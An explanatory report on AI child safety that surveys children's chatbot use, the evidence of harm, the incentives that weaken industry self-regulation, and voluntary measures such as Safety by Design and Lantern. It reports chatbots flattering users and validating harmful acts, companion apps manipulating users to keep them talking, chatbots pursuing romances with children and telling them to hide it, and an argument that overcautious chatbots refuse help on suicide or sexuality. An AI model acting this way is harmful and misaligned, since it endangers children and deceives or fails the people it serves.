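# AI Child Safety: The Limits of Industry Self-Regulation and the Role of Outside Bodies

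## What dangers does AI pose to children, and who checks for them?

AI child safety means keeping AI products from harming people under 18. Some children are harmed by a product they use themselves, typically a chatbot. A child who has never used the product can also be harmed, such as when someone else uses it to turn a school photograph into a fake nude. The companies that sell these products mostly write their own safety rules and check their own compliance. Nonprofits, auditors, regulators and courts also do some of this work, and lawmakers, campaigners and the industry disagree about how much of it these outside bodies should take over.

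Discussion centers on five kinds of harm: chatbots that encourage self-harm or suicide, chatbots that hold sexual or manipulative conversations with minors, emotional dependence on a chatbot, the use of AI to make sexual imagery of children, and misuse of the personal data that children share. The imagery is usually called child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes material made or altered with AI. Some of it comes from "nudify" tools, which alter ordinary photographs to make the people in them appear naked.

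Much of the law concerns "companion chatbots", which California defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots and video game characters. It can include ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as products such as Replika that companies market as friends or romantic partners, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill. The legal duties fall on the "operator", the company that makes the chatbot available to users, whether or not it trained the underlying model.

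### How many children use AI

Most American children now use AI in some form. In March 2026 the survey firm SSRS questioned 1,204 of them, aged 9 to 17, for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a report by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The report found that 86% had used AI and 24% used it every day. Much of this use is just the AI summary at the top of a search page, so the figure for chatbots is more useful here. It was 67% overall and 58% among those aged 9 to 12.

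The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but the limit is not keeping many children out. Common Sense Media asked a second sample, of 1,211 children, about the media they use in their free time, and its Youth AI Safety Institute published the results in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). More than a third of nine-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Nearly half of the whole 9-to-12 group had used one, a lower figure than in March, probably because the question left out schoolwork.

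Other surveys give a similar picture for teenagers. For the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Of these, 64% had used a chatbot and more than a quarter did so daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. The highest figure, 90%, comes from the Jed Foundation (JED), a suicide-prevention nonprofit, and was reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). It deserves some caution as a national estimate because the roughly 5,500 students attended 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the foundation (The Jed Foundation, *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

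Estimates of how many children turn to AI for comfort depend heavily on how the question is worded. Only 12% of the teenagers in the Pew survey said they had got emotional support from a chatbot. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 37% of AI users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. JED's figure is nearly two-thirds, but it includes using a chatbot when "overwhelmed", which would cover the 17-year-old who told NPR that she has a chatbot put her tasks in order. Probably between an eighth and a third of young Americans have taken their feelings to an AI. But only 5% of the children in the March survey would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem.

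### How good the evidence of harm is

The evidence is firmest for sexual imagery, because trained analysts look at the material and judge it against a legal definition. The main counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery and works to get it taken offline. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos. Videos alone went from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. In the first half of 2026 the analysts assessed another 6,310 images, 40% more than the roughly 4,500 of the whole previous year, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). (The 4,500 is about what remains of the 8,029 after taking out the videos, so this compares images with images.)

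These figures count only what analysts found, and they would rise if the IWF looked harder, but search effort is a poor explanation for a jump from 13 videos to 3,443. AI material is still a small share of all the CSAM the charity deals with.

AI-generated sexual imagery harms real children even when no abuse was filmed. People can train image models on photographs of actual abuse, which victimises the survivors again, and they can start from an innocent picture of a child they know. British children can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a helpline that the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). These reports include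 images that someone edited without AI. Analysts confirmed that imagery in 268 of the reports met the legal threshold for abuse material, but not that AI had produced it.

Some of the people making these images are children. In a survey of 1,314 US teenagers by Common Sense Media and the communications firm Burson, 11% of boys and 4% of girls said they had made AI pornography (Common Sense Media, 2026). The survey also found that almost a quarter of the teenagers had seen AI-generated sexual material showing themselves or someone they knew.

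The best document on sexual conversation between chatbots and minors is an internal Meta policy that Reuters obtained in August 2025. As Nguyen, Meyer and Levine recount in *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, the policy allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. It is strong evidence of what Meta permitted, but it doesn't show how often such conversations happened. Survey data only partly fill that gap. Among the chatbot users in Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age", but that wording could cover almost anything, including a swear word. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult, so complaints from parents probably understate the problem.

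Most of the harm described in those complaints is alleged rather than documented. In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 US states wrote to 13 AI companies about reports they had received from parents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists some of these reports, which describe chatbots with adult personas that pursued romances with children and told them to hide this from their parents, and chatbots that claimed to be real people who felt abandoned, apparently to hold the child's attention. The gravest allegations come from families who have sued OpenAI and Character.AI after teenagers died by suicide. Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish whether its words caused a death, and a legal complaint gives only one side's account.

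Independent evidence gives some reason to take the allegations seriously. SickKids' *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from a Canadian children's hospital, cites a simulation study in which 4 in 10 chatbots offering therapeutic support endorsed at least half of the harmful ideas put to them. Part of the explanation is probably sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their welfare. In a 2026 *Science* paper cited by the California committee, Cheng and colleagues found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. These findings don't prove any particular family's case, but they make the general pattern less surprising, since a model that tends to validate what users say is a poor source of support for a child in despair.

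Emotional dependence is the least certain of the five dangers. One in five AI users in the March survey said it would be hard to go a month without AI, as did 42% of daily users. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. But lonely children may seek out chatbots, and Common Sense Media warns that a single survey cannot show whether AI use leads to loneliness, loneliness leads to AI use, or something else causes both. JED's researchers give the same warning about their finding that students who use AI when in distress report worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest both that unhappy children turn to AI and that AI may make things worse.

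There is also evidence against widespread attachment to AI. In the free-time survey, 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, and only 11% of teenage AI users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". So any serious dependence is probably concentrated in a minority. This would still be worrying if those children were already struggling, and there are hints that they were. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would take a personal problem to a chatbot before any person, compared with 2% of the happiest children.

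AI companies' data collection is well documented, but harm from it is not. The companies routinely store what users type, and children confide in chatbots partly because the conversation feels private. SickKids also cites research on romantic chatbot apps that found mismatches between what the chatbots told users about data collection and what the official privacy policies said. The hospital worries that companies or third parties may use a child's disclosures in ways nobody agreed to, though its brief gives no cases of this happening.

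### Who writes the rules

Under self-regulation, companies write the rules for their own conduct, alone or through a trade body, and check compliance themselves. Meta, for example, wrote and applied its own chatbot policy, and the public learned of it from a leak. Self-regulation can also be strict. After families had sued, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18. Governments sometimes write the rules, as Canada did with its voluntary code for generative AI, but a company that signs such a code faces no penalty for ignoring it.

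Under co-regulation, industry drafts or runs the rules and a public authority can approve, reject, replace or enforce them. Australia uses this model. In September 2025 its eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registered six industry codes that cover chatbots and AI companions, among other services. Registration gave the codes legal force, and a company that breaks one risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

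Under statutory regulation, a legislature writes the duties into law. California's SB 243, which passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user, at least every three hours of continuing conversation, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

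### The four functions of oversight

All three arrangements require the same four jobs: setting a standard, testing products against it, publishing the results, and forcing correction when a product fails. An organisation can be very good at one of these jobs and have no power to do another. An "outside body" is any organisation, other than the company itself, that does at least one of them, such as a nonprofit, an auditor, a regulator or a court. A trade body counts as part of the industry because the companies run it.

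| | Set the standard | Test against it | Publish the result | Force correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes, for itself | Yes, with full access | If it chooses | Yes, by changing its own product |
| Trade body | Yes, for its members | If members agree | If members agree | Weakly: it can expel a member |
| Nonprofit | Yes, but companies can ignore it | Yes, often without inside access | Yes | No, only through publicity |
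| Auditor | Rarely: it applies criteria from elsewhere | Yes | If the client or the law allows | No |
| Regulator | Yes, within its legal powers | Yes, if it can demand information | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Yes, with orders or penalties |
| Court | Indirectly, through its rulings | No: it weighs evidence from the parties | Yes, in judgments and public filings | Yes, with damages or injunctions |

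The company's row is the strongest in one respect, because the company can both see the conversations and change the model. Anyone else who wants a correction has to persuade or compel the company to make it. But each "yes" in that row depends on the company being willing to act.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit, works on standards for child-safe AI, tests products against them and publishes scorecards. If a company ignores a bad score, the Institute can only publicize it further. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so it also has a conflict of interest to manage. The IWF can do a little more, since it can work to get an illegal image removed and block it from spreading. But it can't make a developer withdraw the tool that produced the image. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, has called on the government to step in if companies will not design safer products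 themselves.

Auditors have a different weakness, which is that the value of their work depends on the standard they check against. Even an honest and competent auditor checking Meta's chatbots against Meta's own policy in early 2025 could have passed a "romantic" conversation with a 14-year-old, because the fault was in the policy itself.

An outside body substitutes for self-regulation when it performs one of the four functions instead of the company, and supplements it when both perform the function. The Institute supplements self-regulation when it tests a chatbot that the maker also tests. It would be substituting if the maker dropped its own child-safety testing and relied on the Institute's. A law can substitute for self-regulation in one function and leave others to the company. SB 243 substitutes for it in setting the minimum standard, since an operator can no longer decide that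 it needs no suicide protocol, but the law leaves the operator to design the protocol and find out whether it works.

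## Why might AI companies neglect child safety when left to themselves?

The main reason to doubt self-regulation is that companies' incentives may work against child safety, even when their staff care about children. This argument has four premises. Some features that harm children also keep them using the product. A company that removes those features may lose users to a competitor that keeps them. Parents and regulators can't see most of what a company knows about its product. And when a product hurts a child, the family bears much of the loss. If all four are true, a company that writes and checks its own rules will tend to make them laxer than families would want.

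### Features that harm users and also attract them

The best evidence that one feature can do both concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 leading models take the user's side. This *Science* paper is also the source of the 49% figure for AI's validation of bad behaviour. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. When given statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a side.

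Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Yet people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to fix sycophancy, because it brings users back even though it harms them.

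The study's participants were not children but people with an average age of 38, and nobody knows whether a 13-year-old would react more or less strongly. The experiments also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not what they later did. Because the experiments compared an affirming chatbot with a disapproving one, some of the 13% may just reflect a dislike of criticism, in which case a company would lose less by making its chatbot neutral.

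In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Afterwards, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people, so this is a small harm, at least over three weeks.

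The most serious counter-evidence is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, for which the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 standard problems, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and let them discuss some of these with a chatbot first. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but its advice still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Of the experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic version, which users found less useful and less enjoyable and were somewhat less willing to use again. A comparison of 102 other models did not show sycophancy rising over time.

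These findings are compatible with Cheng's if people like some flattery but tire of too much. A company would then have a reason to keep the flattery already in its models, but not to add more. A decision about investments is also very different from a teenager's quarrel with her mother, where there may be nobody else in the conversation to give the other side.

Some opponents of regulation accept that users like sycophancy. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), treats the *Science* paper as proof of this. It argues against banning sycophancy because many people use chatbots for that kind of affirmation. That may be a good argument against a ban, but it also supports the idea that removing sycophancy would hurt a company commercially.

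Besides sycophancy, another feature of this kind is emotional manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six companion apps, including Character.AI, by having a language model play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye. Among the 1,200 replies collected, it identified six types of manipulation. Some replies ignored the goodbye, and others implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot. Such replies seem to have no purpose other than keeping the user in the conversation.

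### Competition between companies

OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests that competition can work against safety. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the company made ChatGPT riskier for some users while trying to make it appeal to more people, and later made it safer. In October its executives declared a "code orange". According to Gizmodo's summary of the Times report, they said that competition was intense and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and they set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The executives evidently worried that the safety measures had driven users away, though this doesn't prove that they had.

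Children can also change products easily. Mary Engle, in *AI Chatbot Companions*, points out that tech-savvy children can evade parental controls, open new accounts or switch apps. Engle is an executive at BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation schemes.

A simple game with invented profit figures shows why a single company would find this pressure hard to resist. In the game, two companies each choose a strict or a lax policy on child safety.

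| | Company B is strict | Company B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is strict** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **Company A is lax** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to be strict or lax about child safety. If B is strict, A earns 4 by being strict or 5 by being lax. If B is lax, A earns 1 by being strict or 2 by being lax. A earns 1 more by being lax whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both are lax and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions at one company don't solve it, because a company that becomes strict alone cuts its profit from 2 to 1.

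A penalty can change the result. Let *p* be the probability that someone catches and punishes a lax company, and let *F* be the fine. A lax company pays *pF* in fines on average, so it can expect 5 − *pF* against a strict rival and 2 − *pF* against a lax one. Strictness earns more in both cases once *pF* is greater than 1. A fine of 5 with a one-in-ten chance of punishment costs only 0.5 on average, so both companies stay lax. If the chance rises to three in ten, the average cost is 1.5 and both turn strict. They then earn 4 each and pay no fines, which is more than the 2 each earned with no penalty. A company could therefore sincerely ask for regulation that binds its competitors too.

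Legislators can set the penalty, *F*, directly. The version of SB 1119 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 proposed civil penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company $500 million. But if the chance of punishment, *p*, were 1%, the expected cost would be $5 million, and a large company might make more than that by being lax. Raising *p* is harder because somebody outside the company has to find the violation. This is the main reason for requiring audits.

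### Hidden information and costs that fall on families

A parent who tries out a chatbot for an evening can't learn how it treats a despairing 14-year-old after months of conversation. The company has the chat logs, its own test results and figures on how long children use the chatbot. Even regulators may have to compel companies to hand over such information. Engle notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven AI companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement.

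Sometimes an AI company doesn't know how its product affects users. OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2024, according to The New York Times. That autumn, its researchers worked with a team at MIT to analyse survey responses from more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people for a month. OpenAI deserves some credit for doing the study, since a company that checks itself can decide what not to investigate. An unwelcome finding can force it to change a popular product and may be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

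Companies also gain less from being careful when customers can't see how safe a product is. Economists call this problem the "market for lemons", after the slang for bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for the good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. Similarly, if parents can't tell which chatbots are safer, a company that spends heavily on making its chatbot safe for a suicidal teenager will struggle to win customers by doing so.

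The harm falls mainly on the child and the family. It costs the company money only if customers leave, a court awards damages or a regulator imposes a penalty. A girl whose classmate puts her photograph through a nudify tool cannot put pressure on the tool's maker by leaving, because she was never a customer. Lawsuits can make companies pay for some of the harm. Under California's chatbot law, SB 243, an injured person can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But the family first has to discover what the chatbot wrote and then prove that it caused the injury.

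One company's failure to protect children can also hurt its competitors. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) observes that a whole industry often suffers when it fails to self-regulate. A scandal at one chatbot company can make parents and legislators suspicious of all of them. Because the damage is shared, each company has less incentive to be careful, but the companies also have a common reason to police one another.

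### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

Chemical companies had the same shared reason to act in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the proportion of the US public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the main American trade body launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies, but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress, and the trade body never expelled a company for falling short.

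King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Members then cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some of the statistical models. That difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between the companies, so their study is good evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement, but not that it slowed it down. They suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes bad performers look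 like good ones.

Later research makes the record look worse on pollution and better on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses data up to 2001 and adjusts for companies having chosen whether to join. It estimates that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

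Incentives probably explain the contrast. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours and few people notice it. Companies would therefore have had much stronger reasons of their own to follow the advice on accidents than the advice on emissions.

From 2005, Responsible Care required certification by independent auditors, but this did not obviously help. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. One probable reason is that the auditors had to confirm that a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, not that it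 performed at any particular level (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013 draft).

Self-regulation has worked better where a regulator was watching. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators monitored them heavily, and less likely if they had poor compliance records. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short) found that facilities that committed to report their own violations had fewer toxic releases afterwards, but only if their records were already clean. Voluntary promises therefore seem to work best at companies with good records, where they are least needed.

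The nuclear power industry is the usual example of successful self-regulation. King and Lenox cite research crediting its industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies and limited competition, and the Institute could turn to a government regulator with real powers. It twice gave that regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation or on pressure from campaign groups.

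Chatbots are very different from chemical plants, so the comparison can't prove that AI companies will behave the same way. It may even understate the problem. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises only because the law already made factories report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies have no comparable duty to report harm to children. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but a high number could mean either that many users are in distress or that the chatbot is good at detecting it.

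### The case for self-regulation

The best arguments for self-regulation hold even if companies' motives can't be trusted. One is that companies know more than legislatures and can act faster. They can see how a safeguard performs across millions of conversations and change it within days, while a legislature may take a year to pass a rule, and the feature it covers may be gone by then. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots in August 2026, and many define the product so broadly that rules meant for AI companions would also cover ordinary assistants.

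Neglecting child safety can also hurt companies. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, presumably because the industry's bad reputation hurt them most. A company like Google has many other products that a scandal over children could damage. Lawsuits can add to the pressure before any legislature has written a detailed rule.

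The most distinctive argument in the United States concerns free speech. ITIF argues that a law against content "harmful" to children would probably violate the First Amendment if the government decided what counts as harmful, and that bans and time limits would face similar challenges. A private company can impose such restrictions on its own product, for example by stopping its chatbot from flirting with teenagers, without having to defend the decision in court as a restriction on speech. If ITIF is right, some protections for American children will have to come from companies, because the government cannot require them. The argument has less force in countries such as Australia, where industry codes for chatbots already carry legal penalties, and it doesn't rule out every kind of American law.

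ITIF also warns that vague legal duties can make companies too cautious. A company that fears being sued over any conversation about suicide could block the subject, along with eating disorders and sexuality, and turn away children who need help. The two-company game leaves out this risk because it includes only the companies' profits and assumes that stricter is always better for children. According to ITIF, more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health professionals, so some children may have nobody else to talk to if a chatbot refuses.

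But ITIF supports some regulation. It wants Congress to require devices to offer a setting that signals to apps that the user is a child, and it approves of the crisis-referral rules in SB 243. It also wants the industry to develop shared standards on matters such as emotional dependency and self-harm.

BBB National Programs has run a self-regulatory programme for children's advertising since 1974. Its *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* aims to bring chatbot developers together with consumer brands, mental-health professionals and advocacy groups to explore standards for young users. Engle presents it as an alternative to slow legislation and to relying "on AI companies to police themselves", and she calls the companies' existing measures "not enough". So far the organisation has published a guide to the risks of generative AI for children and is inviting companies to take part. Its description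 of the initiative mentions no penalty for companies that ignore any resulting standard, and a lack of penalties was also the weakness of Responsible Care.

A weak self-regulation programme may also remove the threat of regulation that makes companies behave. Researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) surveyed people about their support for stricter regulation and used simulations to estimate how often its supporters would win politically. Supporters won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when many companies adopted shallow rules, and 4% when many adopted demanding ones. Companies could thus get about four-fifths of the political benefit of demanding rules by adopting shallow ones.

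### When self-regulation is likely to work

The two-company game can also show when the optimists are right. Suppose parents notice when a company is lax, and enough of them leave that a lone lax company earns 3 instead of 5. A company now earns more by being strict if its rival is strict (4 against 3), but still earns more by being lax if its rival is lax (2 against 1). Each company will be strict as long as it trusts the other to be. A trade body could create that trust with a shared code and honest reporting, without needing to fine anyone.

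Repeated competition can help keep companies strict even with the original payoffs. Suppose each company threatens to be lax permanently if the other is ever lax. A company that breaks the agreement earns 5 once and then 2 in every later period, instead of 4 in each period. With these numbers, staying strict is more profitable if a company values the next period's profit at more than a third of this period's. But each company must be able to see when the other cheats, and that gets harder as more companies enter the market. A start-up that expects to run out of money within a year may also not care much about later periods.

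Self-regulation should work best when the harm is easy to see and the company has a valuable name to protect. Sexual conversation between a well-known chatbot and a 13-year-old meets both conditions, since one screenshot can cause a scandal. Even so, Meta's policy on such conversations stayed secret until it was leaked. Emotional dependence is a much harder case because it can build up over months without any single message that would alarm a parent, and it may look like customer loyalty in the company's figures. The incentive to ignore it is probably strongest for a small company whose only product is a companion app.

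## What have AI companies' voluntary measures achieved?

Since 2024, AI companies have had some real achievements through voluntary measures, especially against sexual imagery of children, where they have cooperated most. They have mostly acted early on harms that were cheap to prevent or threatened their reputation, and on other harms mainly after outsiders complained. This is what we would expect if their incentives explain their behaviour.

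### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, ten companies promised to stop people from using their AI systems to make CSAM. The nonprofits All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which builds technology against child sexual abuse, organised the commitments. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, an image-generation company, joined that July. xAI and Character.AI did not sign. Four months before the companies made the commitments, Stanford researchers had found suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models.

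The commitments cover three stages. When developing a model, a company should remove CSAM from the training data, test whether the model can produce it, and find ways to mark images as AI-generated. When releasing the model, it should block abusive requests and results. After release, it should keep its services from spreading harmful tools, such as nudify apps. The companies also agreed to publish their progress, according to Thorn. The commitments address only sexual harm, so they don't cover other risks, such as chatbots that encourage children to self-harm.

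The organisers recommended a progress report every three months. Only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed (Portnoff, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*), and the larger companies chose to report once a year. The first annual results, in Portnoff and Simpson's *Safety by Design* (2025), cover the year to April 2025. Google said it had written more than 19,000 test prompts and used them to evaluate over 700,000 model responses in 2024. Anthropic said it had found and reported 859 instances of CSAM that users had uploaded, but it was still setting up a system to match its training data against lists of known abuse images.

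All these figures come from the companies, and Thorn did not check them. Mistral AI said it had audited 100% of its datasets, but this refers to a general filter for nudity and other adult content, which can miss CSAM. Invoke said it had not yet identified a case in which its filter missed an abusive request, but it may never learn of the requests its filter misses.

Civitai, which hosts image models made by other people, gave the most detailed figures. Since joining, it had detected 338,292 prompts seeking sexual material involving children, and 191 AI-generated abuse images among the results. The image count may be low because Civitai blocked nearly all the prompts before they produced anything. The company may also have missed some images, since by its own account its detectors for finished images were only 75% to 80% accurate. Outsiders would need an independent sample of the images to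 know how many it missed.

Companies could also choose whether Thorn compared their actions with their promises. In the chapter on developing models, Portnoff and Simpson make this comparison for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. They note that Metaphysic had not made testing for CSAM a consistent part of its work. Invoke's hosted service had no system for detecting abuse images that users uploaded or its models produced. The four companies look worse than their larger peers partly because they agreed to this comparison.

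Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, calls the results "real wins" and concludes that the approach works when companies apply it rigorously, but that conclusion is too strong for unverified figures. The companies took concrete steps, such as removing hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery, and publishing the gaps at even four companies is useful. The IWF's count of AI-generated abuse videos still rose steeply in 2025, but this doesn't show that the signatories failed, because offenders can use open models that anyone can download and alter. Thorn found that almost no open-source releases included a way to mark their output as AI-generated.

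### The Tech Coalition and Lantern

The Tech Coalition is a trade body of 60 technology companies that works against online child sexual abuse. Its board consists of senior staff from member companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Roblox, Snap and TikTok. The board reviews members' progress, so the industry is checking itself, although some board members are child-safety specialists.

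Members of the Tech Coalition completed 317 "mileposts" in 2025, up from 122 in 2024, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*. A milepost is a voluntary improvement, such as adopting a detection tool. The figures come from a survey of members and count the measures companies have adopted, so they are weak evidence of how well the measures work. For example, 42 members ask users to declare their own age, a check that a nine-year-old can get past by typing a false birthday. This is still the most common form of age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a child). Only 26 members check documents and 20 analyse faces.

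The Coalition's most substantial project is Lantern, which it launched in 2023 so that companies could warn one another about offenders. An abuser may meet a child in a game, move to a messaging app and demand money through a payment service, and each company sees only what happens on its own service. When a Lantern member finds abuse, it can share a "signal", such as a web address, an account name or a hash (a digital fingerprint of a known image). Other members then check their own services for a match, and a person must review the case before the company acts.

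Lantern has helped to protect identifiable children. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which a signal from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to a man who was apparently coercing boys into making sexual material. He seemed to be a head coach at a children's football academy in Britain, and police later arrested him. In another case, Meta reported a 13-year-old girl in Brazil who may have abused her infant sibling, and the police intervened during a live call. Signals from that case also allowed Discord and the file-hosting service MEGA to remove accounts. The Coalition selected these examples, and in the Brazilian case Meta's direct report, not Lantern, brought in the police. But in the Twitch case, sharing the signal achieved something neither company could have done alone.

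Lantern has so far done less about AI. Members shared 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025, up from 327 in 2024, and most were links to nudify services. The Coalition attributes all of these signals to social media companies and wants to bring in more companies that offer AI products in 2026. Outsiders also can't inspect the database. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, the programme is closed to nonprofits, researchers and governments. BSR, a consultancy the Coalition hired to assess Lantern's effects on human rights, had advised it to look into third-party audits and access for trusted researchers as the programme matured.

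### What counts of enforcement actions show

In April 2026 the Tech Coalition announced that Lantern had contributed to more than 350,000 enforcement actions since its launch (*Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025*, 2026), but the annual figures give a different impression.

| Lantern | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled | 26 | 31 |
| Companies contributing regularly | 12 | 23 |
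| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Total actions fell by about 68%, from 244,207 to 76,928, even though more companies took part. There may have been less abuse to find, the signals may have been less useful, or companies may have recorded their actions differently. The Tech Coalition gives some support to the last two explanations. It wants companies to share more account details and fewer old signals, and it warns that changes in how companies track results affect comparisons between years. The true number of actions may also be higher, because members report outcomes voluntarily.

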